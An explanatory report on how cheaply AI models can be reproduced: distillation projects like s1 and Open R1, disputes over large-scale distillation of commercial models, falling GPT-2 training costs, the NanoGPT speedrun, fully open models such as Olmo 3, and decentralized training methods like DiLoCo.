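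The rest of s1's score came from a trick the team called budget forcing. When the model was about to stop reasoning, software added the word "Wait," which sometimes led it to check its work and correct a mistake. With this change, s1 solved 17 AIME problems instead of 15. The team also presented s1 as the first open reproduction of o1's steady improvement with longer reasoning. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) found that this pattern came largely from cutting the reasoning short, which lowered the other scores without raising the best one. A copy could therefore show the same pattern as o1 without gaining the same ability.

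Hugging Face's *Open R1* had a larger aim, to rebuild all the parts of R1's training that DeepSeek had kept private. The company invited volunteers to help and set out three steps: distill R1, reproduce its reinforcement learning, and train a base model into a reasoning model in several stages. It completed the distillation in May 2025. A year later, the project's page still listed only that step as complete.

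Open R1's distilled model performs about as well as a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 and released. Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Distill-7B* gives AIME scores of 52.7% for Open R1's model and 51.3% for DeepSeek's, but 89.0% and 93.5% on an easier set of mathematics problems. R1 itself scored 79.8% on AIME. Open R1 was more successful with a narrow skill. A 32-billion-parameter model that it trained on R1's solutions to programming-contest problems beat R1 on a set of olympiad problems.

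Sky-T1 and OpenR1-Distill-7B gave the public little new ability, because the models they learned from, QwQ and R1, were already free to download and scored higher on AIME. The two projects mainly contributed open data and code, which made the next attempt easier.

TinyZero used reinforcement learning without a teacher model. A Berkeley group trained a small Qwen model on puzzles from the game Countdown, where the player combines a set of numbers to reach a target. The model learned to solve them for under $30 of computing. Jiayi Pan, who led the work, claimed to have reproduced R1-Zero only in that game, although The Independent's headline, *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game*, suggests a copy of the whole chatbot. R1-Zero is a version of R1 that DeepSeek trained purely with reinforcement learning. The group showed that this training method worked on a small scale, but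 it did not build a model that reasons as well as R1.

### How much was already in the base model?

Muennighoff and colleagues suspected that their base model had learned to reason during pretraining and that training on 1,000 examples had only activated the ability. Their data gives this some support. Only 54% of the reasoning traces in the training set ended in a correct answer, yet the model improved greatly, so it was probably learning how to work through problems more than it was learning the answers.

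Researchers can test for hidden ability by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability p on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the score on the first attempt but not the score after hundreds of attempts, it has probably made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, without adding new ones.

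*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) applied this test to versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reinforcement learning did not extend what the base model could do. DeepSeek's distilled version solved more problems than the base model however many attempts each had, so distillation had added abilities the base lacked. The result for reinforcement learning is disputed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites other studies in which longer, carefully controlled training did extend what a model could solve.

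Researchers also disagree about what distillation adds. The 2025 comparison of the Qwen models attributed the gains to new patterns of reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) attributed them to new knowledge, after comparing DeepSeek's distilled model with one trained only on questions that the base model could already answer correctly at least some of the time. The difference matters to a small group because a few examples can demonstrate a way of reasoning, but teaching a model a large body of knowledge takes many more.

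A rough comparison suggests that both explanations are partly right. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with 800,000 examples, and that model scored 72.6% on AIME, 46 points above the 26.7% that Muennighoff and colleagues measured for their base model. Their s1 model gained 23 points from 1,000 examples, before they added budget forcing. s1 thus achieved half the gain with about a thousandth of the data, which is hard to explain unless much of the ability was latent. The other half may have needed more examples, although DeepSeek also had a stronger teacher model.

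The quality of the base mattered in other experiments too. NovaSky's first attempts with 7 and 14 billion parameters brought only modest gains, and the smaller models often repeated themselves. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports what happened when researchers trained a Llama model with just 3 billion parameters on traces from three commercial models:

| Training data | Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH) |
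|---|---|---|
| none | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| reasoning traces | 52–55% | 12–16% |

Nearly all the improvement on the easy problems came from seeing the working, but on the hard ones the working added at most five points to what the student model gained from final answers alone. Training on a good teacher model's solutions could get this small model to do school arithmetic step by step, but couldn't make up for most of what it lacked in harder mathematics.

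*General Decision Models* (October 2026) found a similar limit at a larger scale. Several groups had tried to reproduce Jev, a closed model that makes quick decisions between options. The best copy, with 27 billion parameters, beat Jev by nearly two points on a combined benchmark. But the paper also reports that on hard reasoning tests, distillation recovered a quarter or less of what the teacher model gained by thinking at length. The student had learned to weigh the options without learning to do the intermediate work internally.

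### The dispute over large-scale copying

By 2026, the argument was mostly about companies with strong base models of their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of breaking Anthropic's terms of service to train their models on Claude's outputs. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is roughly 180 times the number of examples in the broad dataset from the 2023 imitation study, which had concluded that copying ChatGPT would take an enormous dataset.

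A small company could have afforded this. Alpaca's examples cost about one cent each, so 16 million would cost about $150,000 at that price. Long reasoning traces from the best models of 2026 would cost much more, and the buyer would still need a good base model and the chips to train it.

More accusations followed in September, when the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said that distillation was at the core of the companies' AI strategy and that DeepSeek had used it to train R1. If so, anyone who distilled R1, as Hugging Face did in 2025, was partly copying American models at second hand.

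Anthropic then accused seven Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), ClawBeat's summary of a news story. On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

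All these figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete with the companies they accuse. They can count requests from suspicious accounts, but they can't see how a rival used the answers. Outsiders can't easily check this either, because a developer that publishes its model's weights can still keep its training data secret. Anthropic also acknowledges that distillation is a common and legitimate technique, which companies use to make cheaper versions of their own models.

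Anthropic warned that models distilled without permission were unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The 2023 study found that copies of ChatGPT produced less toxic text than their base models because they learned to refuse as ChatGPT did. Both can be true because a developer can leave the refusals out of the training data. Less toxic text is also weak evidence that a copy is protected against more serious misuse, such as requests for help with weapons.

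None of this shows how many months distillation saves. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, said in mid-2026 that there was no good analysis of the question, and there still seems to be none. The American agencies said distillation made development times "significantly shorter," and Anthropic said it took a fraction of the time and cost, but neither gave a figure. In October, EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that their disclosures did not measure distillation's role in China's AI industry as a whole.

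Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks distillation probably explains a large part of how open models keep up with closed ones. But he expects it to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, where a model improves through its own attempts (Lambert, 2026, *Open models in perpetual catch-up*). The campaigns that Anthropic reported suggest that in 2026 some companies still thought a stronger model's outputs were worth a great deal of effort to get.

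A developer could measure the effect by training two models from the same base with the same compute, giving only one of them the teacher's outputs, and checking how much longer the other took to reach the same scores. Only a handful of companies could afford that experiment at the scale of the strongest open models, and those accused of copying have little reason to publish the result.

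## How fast does the cost of reproducing a given model fall?

OpenAI's training run for GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. In March 2026, training a model that did slightly better on a set of 22 tests took about $40 of rented computing. The cost therefore halved roughly every eight months. Unlike the distillation projects, these runs started from random weights, so they measure how much cheaper pretraining itself has become.

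### GPT-2 for $40

Most of the price history comes from Andrej Karpathy, who has rebuilt GPT-2 several times and published his code each time. He started with the smallest version, at 124 million parameters. Willison's *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (2024) reports that the training run used eight A100 chips and 10 billion tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of web text. Two months later Karpathy trained a full-size copy in 24 hours on eight of Nvidia's newer H100 chips. Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024) gives the cost as $672 and reports his warning that the program still needed tuning and that he had not tested the model comprehensively.

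His next project, nanochat, is a compact program for training a small chatbot from scratch. In 2026 it gained a public leaderboard ranking entries by how quickly eight H100s can train a model that beats GPT-2.

| Date | Training run | Cost | Test of equality with GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2, 168 hours on 32 TPUs | $43,000 | |
| July 2024 | full-size copy, 24 hours on eight H100s | $672 | HellaSwag |
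| 2025 | nanochat, about 12 hours on eight H100s | $300 | CORE |
| January 29, 2026 | nanochat, 3.04 hours | $73 | CORE |
| March 4, 2026 | nanochat, 2.02 hours | $48 | CORE |
| March 14, 2026 | nanochat, 1.65 hours | $40 | CORE |

The 2025 figure comes from an earlier description of nanochat. RepoPilot, a site that summarizes software projects, lists the March 14 run as the leaderboard's last entry. The 2026 costs assume that the eight chips rent for $24 an hour. Like the 2019 figure, they cover only the final run, and they also exclude the time spent testing the model.

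The choice of test matters because none of these models is better than GPT-2 at everything. In 2024 Karpathy matched GPT-2's accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the best ending for a passage. The nanochat leaderboard uses CORE, an average over 22 tests scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. GPT-2 scores 0.2565 on CORE.

CORE is also noisy. For the record of March 4, Karpathy ran the same training command seven times, and nanochat's *Leaderboard* gives scores from 0.2512 to 0.2677. Three of the seven models scored below GPT-2, but the record stood because the average, 0.2571, was above GPT-2's score. The faster run of March 14 beat GPT-2 by more, with a score of 0.2626 according to Apidog's *train your own chatgpt*. The nanochat models aren't replications by Cottier's strict definition, since their architecture differs from GPT-2's.

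To turn two prices into a halving time, divide the months between them by the number of halvings:

halving time = months ÷ log₂(old cost ÷ new cost)

The Brown students put the cost of their copy at $50,000 in August 2019. By July 2024 the cost had fallen by a factor of 74, to $672, halving every 9.5 months on average. By March 2026 it was $40, a factor of 1,250 below the 2019 figure, which gives an average halving time of 7.7 months. Starting instead from OpenAI's own run in February 2019 gives 8.4 months. In January 2026 Karpathy estimated that the cost falls by a factor of 2.5 each year, equivalent to a halving every nine months (quoted in Willison 2026).

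Between July 2024 and March 2026, the cost halved about every five months. This rate probably overstates any acceleration, because the 2024 program was not fully tuned and the test changed in between.

### Where the savings came from

In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy (2026) attributes the saving to better hardware, software, algorithms and data. He doesn't say how much each contributed, but we can estimate that roughly by combining his figures for the January 2026 run with what researchers know about the original GPT-2.

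| | GPT-2, 2019 | nanochat, January 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | 9 × 10²⁰ | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 21 times fewer |
| Maximum speed per dollar of hourly rent (trillion operations per second) | 53 | 330 | 6.3 times more |
| Share of maximum speed achieved | 11% | 50% | 4.5 times more |

Multiplied together, these gains come to about 595, close to the actual fall in cost from $43,000 to $73. The least certain input is the number of operations in 2019. OpenAI never said how many tokens GPT-2 processed, so the table uses Karpathy's figure of 100 billion, or about ten passes through the dataset. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, thinks this figure could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the true number was three times higher, nanochat used 63 times fewer operations than GPT-2 but made only 1.5 times better use of its chips,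 while the hardware gain would stay the same.

Gundlach made a similar split for the $672 run of 2024 and attributed a factor of about ten to hardware, three to fewer operations and a little over two to everything else. But the hardware factor is based on a maximum H100 speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second, which Nvidia quotes for a special mode that skips half the numbers in a calculation. The maximum is half as high in ordinary 16-bit training, which both of Karpathy's runs used. Hardware therefore accounts for a factor of five or six, and better use of the chips accounts for about twice as much as Gundlach estimated.

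The 2024 run also helps separate the effect of better data from that of better methods. Karpathy used GPT-2's own design but needed fewer than 30 billion tokens, about a third of the original number. The text came from FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb filtered for educational value. Nanochat's January 2026 run used the same dataset and cut the number of operations by another factor of six or seven. Apart from whatever the change of test contributed, most of that second reduction must come from better training methods and architecture.

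Even the first saving came only partly from cleaner text. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 repeatedly on the same pages, while Karpathy trained his model on new text. Gundlach guesses that data quality alone accounted for a factor of two to four, and adds that FineWeb-Edu may suit HellaSwag especially well. If so, the saving would look smaller on other tests.

Such gains can be unpredictable. Karpathy had tried several times to replace the FineWeb-Edu dataset, always with worse results. Another contributor later suggested Nvidia's ClimbMix, which cut the training time by 27%, from 2.76 hours to 2.02. No other change on the leaderboard saved as much. Switching most of the arithmetic to 8-bit numbers saved 4%, and doubling the batch size saved 5%. On March 9, an AI system that ran its own experiments on a smaller model cut the time by another 11%, to 1.80 hours.

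### One improvement at a time

Programmers have documented hundreds of such changes in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest that began in May 2024. Contestants train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on eight H100s until its loss on FineWeb text falls to 3.28, the level Karpathy's version of that model reached. The first record was 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 people had set 77 records and cut the time to 86 seconds, according to METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do.

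The contest fixes the chips and the text, so it measures only improvements in software and methods. The table shows a few of the steps, mostly from the list in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026).

| Change | Record before | Record after | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter limit on how extreme the model's raw predictions can be | 214.2 s | 204 s | 4.8% |
| 8-bit arithmetic in the output layer, plus two adjustments | 204 s | 188.5 s | 7.6% |
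| Newer version of PyTorch, the underlying software | 178 s | 173.8 s | 2.4% |
| Removal of one feed-forward layer | 163.9 s | 163 s | 0.5% |
| Adjustable filter on the output of attention | 81.8 s | 81.2 s | 0.7% |
| Hints from short word sequences | 39.9 s | 6.7 s | 83% |

Most records cut little time and take a lot of work. Three Yale students tried a couple of dozen ideas for the filter, according to *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026). The filter uses a published method to remove information about the current token that each attention step returns but the network already has. The students' first version removed all of this information, and every run just missed the target loss. They then let each part of the attention layer learn how much to remove. This lowered the loss enough to cut 30 of the 1,440 scheduled training steps and save 0.6 seconds.

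Many of the larger gains came from catching up with published research. METR found that ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas by a further factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest by a further factor of 1.6. Adopting a new attention library alone made training 30% faster. METR sorted the records with help from an AI model, so the categories are approximate. The pattern makes sense, though, because the starting program was close to GPT-2's 2019 design and contestants could add five years of other people's discoveries.

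Progress was also uneven. The record stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025, then fell by 20% in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025). In October 2026 Brunborg cut it by a factor of six in one step by giving the model hints retrieved from a store of n-grams (short sequences of tokens). At $24 an hour for the chips, the training run now costs under five cents, compared with $18 in 2024. But large models would probably gain much less from such hints than a tiny one that trains for seconds, because they have already learned the common word sequences.

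### The same calculation for GPT-3

GPT-3 has no such series of cheap copies, but scaling laws give an estimate of how much compute a better-planned run would have saved. In March 2022 DeepMind published a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset were. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. DeepMind's fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives:

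L = 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 ≈ 2.00

The third term is four times the second, which means that OpenAI trained a very large model on too little text. For the same loss L, the training compute, 6ND, is lowest when α times the second term equals β times the third. Cottier calculated this minimum in 2022 and got a model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens with 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of GPT-3's compute.

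That saving now looks too large. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) recovered DeepMind's data points from a chart in its paper and found that the published formula fitted them badly. Their own fit has E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Repeating Cottier's steps with these values gives:

| | GPT-3 as trained | DeepMind's fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 15 billion | 41 billion |
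| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.17 trillion | 0.78 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.7 | 78 | 19 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.14 × 10²³ | 1.05 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| Saving | | 3.0 times | 1.6 times |

The corrected fit also agrees better with how DeepMind trained its Chinchilla model, which used 20 tokens per parameter rather than 78.

The correction makes GPT-3 harder for small groups to match. Cottier thought that a team like EleutherAI could now do so if it collected enough text. His figures put the compute needed at 1.8 times that of GPT-NeoX-20B, but the corrected figures put it at 3.4 times. On the 96 chips EleutherAI had, the training run would take more than eight months instead of less than five.

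Falling computing prices have cut the cost more than the better balance of model size and training text. Karpathy's January 2026 run got about 5.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. At that rate, 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP would cost about $320,000, compared with Cottier's estimate of $12 million for GPT-3's final run. The true cost could be higher, because this figure assumes that hundreds of chips would work together as efficiently as eight, or lower, because it leaves out the improvements in data and methods that made GPT-2 so cheap to reproduce.

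### Do gains on small models hold for large ones?

Researchers call the fall in the compute needed for a given result *algorithmic progress*. The speedrun's 31-fold gain in 22 months, or 6.5 times a year, overstates the rate of this progress because much of the gain came from older discoveries. Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets about 1.6 times a year. METR cites a separate analysis by Parker Whitfill with nearly the same result.

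Neither of those rates includes gains from better data. A rough adjustment for those gains raises Gundlach's estimate to 2.2 times a year, closer to the 2.8 that Ho and colleagues found by comparing published models. Gundlach calls the adjustment hard to interpret because it depends on anecdotal information about GPT-2 and seems to vary with model size.

Some methods from the speedrun work on large models too. Muon, a way of calculating the adjustments to a model's weights, first appeared there, and GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, both very large Chinese models, were later trained with it. When contestants applied the speedrun's methods to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the gains were almost as big as at 124 million. The changes that the AI system found for nanochat also carried over from a model with 12 layers to one with 24.

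Exact settings transfer less reliably between model sizes. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has said that some of its tricks are unlikely to work on larger models. Karpathy found that one of his settings needed a different value in a 20-layer model, and concluded that "small-scale tuning doesn't transfer." The batch size he had chosen for 12 layers was half the best one for 26. All these models are tiny by 2026 standards, so success at 1.5 billion parameters is only modest evidence about what works at a trillion.

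Small experiments can also understate progress. In an earlier study of the years 2012 to 2023, Gundlach and others measured the effect of individual inventions and found that the most important ones, such as the transformer and DeepMind's rule for balancing model size and training text, saved more as compute grew. For models trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP, the study implies a gain of 1.58 times a year, much less than for large models. The speedrun can also lead people to reject a method that would help in a longer run. The Yale students dropped several ways of updating the weights because these need more than 1,500 steps to become useful, which is longer than their whole run.

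The same published idea may help a company training a huge model more than a student training a small one. If so, algorithmic progress makes old models cheaper for everyone to reproduce but still favors the developers with the most compute.

### Cheaper copies of an older model

The falling cost of reproducing GPT-2 shows when a given group can afford to do it, but not whether that group is getting closer to the frontier, because the best models have kept getting more expensive to train.

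GPT-3 came out 15 months after GPT-2. If the cost of reproducing GPT-2 was halving every eight months, it fell by a little less than a factor of four in that time. Meanwhile, the cost of OpenAI's largest training run rose by a factor of about 280, from $43,000 to about $12 million. Anyone who could barely afford to copy GPT-2 in 2019 could do so much more easily by May 2020, but was much further from having the best model.

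Frontier developers also benefit from the cheaper chips and better methods. If these double the effective compute a dollar buys over a year, a university with a constant budget can train a model with twice as much effective compute as before. A company that triples its spending over the same year can use six times as much, so the ratio of its effective compute to the university's triples, even though the cost of reproducing a given model has halved.

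The cost of using models is following a similar pattern. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) tracked the cost of running three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year, with algorithmic progress contributing a factor of about three. But the price of running the best models rose by a factor of three to 18 a year, because they were larger and reasoned at greater length.

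A small budget buys more than it used to. In September 2026 one programmer spent $998 training a model with 3.8 billion parameters for 43 hours on eight Nvidia B200 chips. The model's CORE score was 0.384, compared with 0.310 for an earlier nanochat model that cost about the same (Vergnes, 2026, *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*). Both scores are well above GPT-2's 0.2565, but GPT-2 is weak by current standards. Karpathy likens talking to a model of GPT-2's level to talking to a kindergartener.

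## What can universities and volunteer networks train today?

Universities and non-profit institutes now train models with several times GPT-3's compute, and the best of these come close to company models of the same size. Networks that pool chips over the internet passed GPT-3 in March 2026, almost six years after OpenAI described it. Both remain far below the frontier. The largest university run used about 80 times less compute than Grok 4, a leading model of mid-2025, and the largest networked run used about 1,000 times less.

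### Fully open models

Outsiders can check how a fully open model was built, because its data and code are public. The table lists four recent examples, with training compute calculated as C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For comparison, GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Who supplied the chips |
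|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | EPFL and ETH Zurich | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Switzerland's national supercomputing center |
| Marin | a project led from Stanford | late 2025 | 32 billion | 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Google |
| Olmo 3 | Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) | November 2025 | 32 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Ai2 |
| Olmicro | Ai2 | November 2026 | 2.7 billion | 5.3 trillion | 8.5 × 10²² | Ai2 |

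Ai2, a non-profit in Seattle, has published the most detail about its costs. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the 32-billion-parameter model took 56 days to train on 1,024 H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. Pretraining and two shorter stages on selected text took 47 days, including restarts after crashes, and post-training took nine. The estimate covers one run of the final training recipe, so it leaves out most of the research used to develop that recipe.

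EleutherAI had 96 A100 GPUs to train GPT-NeoX-20B. Ai2, a non-profit, had a cluster about 34 times as powerful, which is the main reason it could train a model with more compute than GPT-3 used when EleutherAI's volunteers could not.

Ai2 released Olmo 3 on November 20, 2025, and an update, Olmo 3.1, on December 12, according to Ai2's *Olmo 3*. The update had more reinforcement learning, and the $2.75 million doesn't include the cost of that extra training. Ettinger and colleagues compare Olmo 3.1 with other open models, including K2-V2, a fully open model from the LLM360 project, and Qwen 3, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in April 2025. The scores are percentages.

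| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think (32B) | K2-V2 (70B) | Qwen 3 (32B) | OLMo 2 (32B) | Apertus (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 80.6 | 78.4 | 80.8 | 4.6 | 0.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 | 78.4 | 90.2 | 10.6 | 9.7 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 68.1 | 57.7 | 37.3 | 36.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 86.4 | 88.4 | 88.8 | 77.1 | 70.2 |
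| GPQA (PhD-level science) | 57.5 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 36.4 | 27.9 |

Ai2's Olmo 3.1 roughly matched Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B in contest mathematics, beat it easily at following instructions and scored ten points lower in science. Alibaba had trained its model on about six times as many tokens. But none of the models in this comparison has more than 70 billion parameters, and the strongest open-weight models of late 2025 were far larger (DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion), so Ai2 had not matched the best open-weight models that companies had released.

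The comparison also includes no closed model. To estimate the lag, one can look for the first closed model that scored at least as high on each test:

- On AIME, Olmo 3.1 was level with DeepSeek's R1, which had matched OpenAI's o1 and scored 79.8% eleven months earlier. The lag behind o1 was therefore about a year.
- On GPQA, o1-preview had already scored above 70% in September 2024, so the lag was at least 15 months.
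- On MMLU, OpenAI had reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023, exactly Olmo's score 33 months later.

The figures are rough because each developer ran the tests in its own way, but the pattern is plausible. Reasoning methods spread quickly once DeepSeek had described them, whereas broad knowledge depends on a model's size and how much text it was trained on. GPT-NeoX-20B was also furthest behind GPT-3 on factual recall.

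How far Ai2's earlier model, OLMo 2 32B, lagged behind OpenAI's models depends on which one it is compared with. Ai2 released it in March 2025 and called it the first fully open model to beat GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on a set of academic benchmarks (quoted in Willison, 2025). GPT-4o mini was then eight months old, but it was OpenAI's small, cheap model. Two years before OLMo 2's release, GPT-4 had already scored higher on MMLU than OLMo 2 did.

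OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 have the same number of parameters. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 was trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, so the two models used about the same pretraining compute. The jump from 5% to 81% on AIME within nine months came from better data and from training the model to reason. Some of that data was synthetic reasoning traces, so Olmo's reasoning doesn't come only from Ai2's own pretraining.

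Apertus's developers used nearly six times as much compute as Ai2 used for Olmo 3, yet Apertus scored about as well on MMLU as GPT-3.5 had in early 2023 and solved almost no AIME problems. They had not trained it to reason at length and had other aims, such as covering more than 1,000 languages. A forecaster who looked only at training compute would have ranked Apertus well ahead of Olmo 3.

EleutherAI went back to building datasets. Its first, the Pile, had included copyrighted books. In June 2025 the group and its partners released the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters on it, called Comma, which performed about as well as Meta's first two LLaMA models of that size. The larger run used 2 trillion tokens and took 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, only one and a half times what GPT-NeoX-20B took in 2022. Comma is good evidence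 that a developer can match the small models of 2023 using only public-domain and openly licensed text, but it provides little evidence about whether such text would be enough for a model hundreds of times larger.

### Smaller models and less certain money

Ai2's newest models are smaller than Olmo 3. Ai2 released Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model, in March 2026. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five models for researchers with modest hardware. The largest took about a week to train on 128 Nvidia B300 chips and averaged 56.5 on Ai2's benchmarks. SmolLM3, a similar model trained on more than twice as many tokens, averaged 56.7. The smallest Olmicro model, with 275 million parameters, takes about a day to pretrain on one eight-chip server.

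These models are useful for studying how abilities develop, since Ai2 also published 1,707 partly trained versions, but they don't bring Ai2 closer to the frontier. The institute released training software for large mixture-of-experts models in October 2026, so a bigger model may follow.

Money is a likely reason for caution. Ai2's main backer is now a $3.1 billion foundation set up under the instructions of Ai2's late founder, Paul Allen. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*, the foundation prefers applied AI to costly frontier research and is replacing annual funding with individual proposals. Microsoft has also hired Hannaneh Hajishirzi, who led the Olmo project. GeekWire reports that Ai2 has full funding for its 2026 programs and is keeping a five-year, $152 million project to build open models for science, backed by Nvidia and the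 US National Science Foundation. Spread evenly, the $152 million comes to about $30 million a year, which would pay for several more runs like Olmo 3 but not for one a hundred times larger.

### How distant computers can train one model

Groups without a large cluster can try to pool many small ones. In ordinary training, as with GPT-NeoX-20B, the chips combine their adjustments after every step, which is quick inside a data center but far too slow over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek's V3 this way over home connections with upload speeds of 60 megabits per second would take 5,000 years.

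In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method called DiLoCo, in which the computers communicate far less often:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains alone on its own text for a number of steps, H, and ends up with slightly different weights, θᵣ.
3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved: Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ.
4. The sites exchange these changes and average them.
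5. An "outer optimizer" applies the average to the shared weights: θ_new = θ − α × average(Δᵣ). All sites then start again from θ_new.

The number α sets how far the shared weights move. When it is 1, as in the simplest version, the new weights are the average of the weights the sites arrived at. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous rounds' changes.

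Douillard and colleagues found that sites could train for up to 500 steps without communicating, with only a small loss of performance. That cuts communication by a factor of 500 and reduces Epoch's figure of 5,000 years to ten. Ten years is still too long, so later projects also compressed the changes before sending them. The table shows how much data each site would have to upload, on average, per training step for a model with 10 billion parameters.

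| Method | Data per step | Upload time per step at 60 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange after every step, 32 bits per parameter | 320 gigabits | 89 minutes |
| DiLoCo, exchange every 100 steps | 3.2 gigabits | 53 seconds |
| The same with 8 bits per parameter | 0.8 gigabits | 13 seconds |
| SparseLoCo, exchange every 30 steps | 0.07 gigabits | 1.2 seconds |

SparseLoCo reduces data transfer so much because each site sends only its largest changes to the weights. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and picks the 64 that have changed most in each block. For each, it sends 2 bits for the size of the change and 12 for its position. One block then takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a reduction by a factor of 146. The site keeps most of what it did not send and adds it to the next round's changes,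 so it eventually sends small but persistent changes too.

Training this way still reduces performance. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing compute by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase in sites has the same effect, training across n sites divides effective compute by 1.5 raised to the power of log₈ n, or about 6 for 10,000 sites. Nobody has tested the method near that scale.

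### What the networks have built

The four largest published runs are only partly grassroots projects. Outsiders supplied much of the computing power, but startups organized all four. Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-1, Nous Research built Consilience, Covenant AI built Covenant-72B, and Pluralis Research built Pluralis-8B.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Participants | MMLU |
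|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | up to 14 approved sites with 112 H100s | 32.7 |
| Consilience, first run | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | approved sites | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | at least 70, with 20 or fewer contributing at a time | 67.1 |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² | 330 machines, about 60 at a time | not given |

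Lidin and colleagues tested the first three models with the same program. INTELLECT-1 did slightly worse than Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, which was smaller and a year older but took 40% more compute to train. Consilience scored no better than guessing on MMLU, even though it took nearly five times as much compute to train as INTELLECT-1. The amount of compute used in a networked run is therefore a poor guide to how good the model is.

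Covenant-72B was the first of these models to beat GPT-3. It scored 67% on MMLU and 76% on Winogrande, compared with about 33% and 70% for GPT-3 in EleutherAI's tests. Covenant-72B was trained with about one and a half times as much compute as GPT-3. Better training text probably explains much of the improvement, since Covenant AI could use a large, carefully filtered public dataset that didn't exist in 2020.

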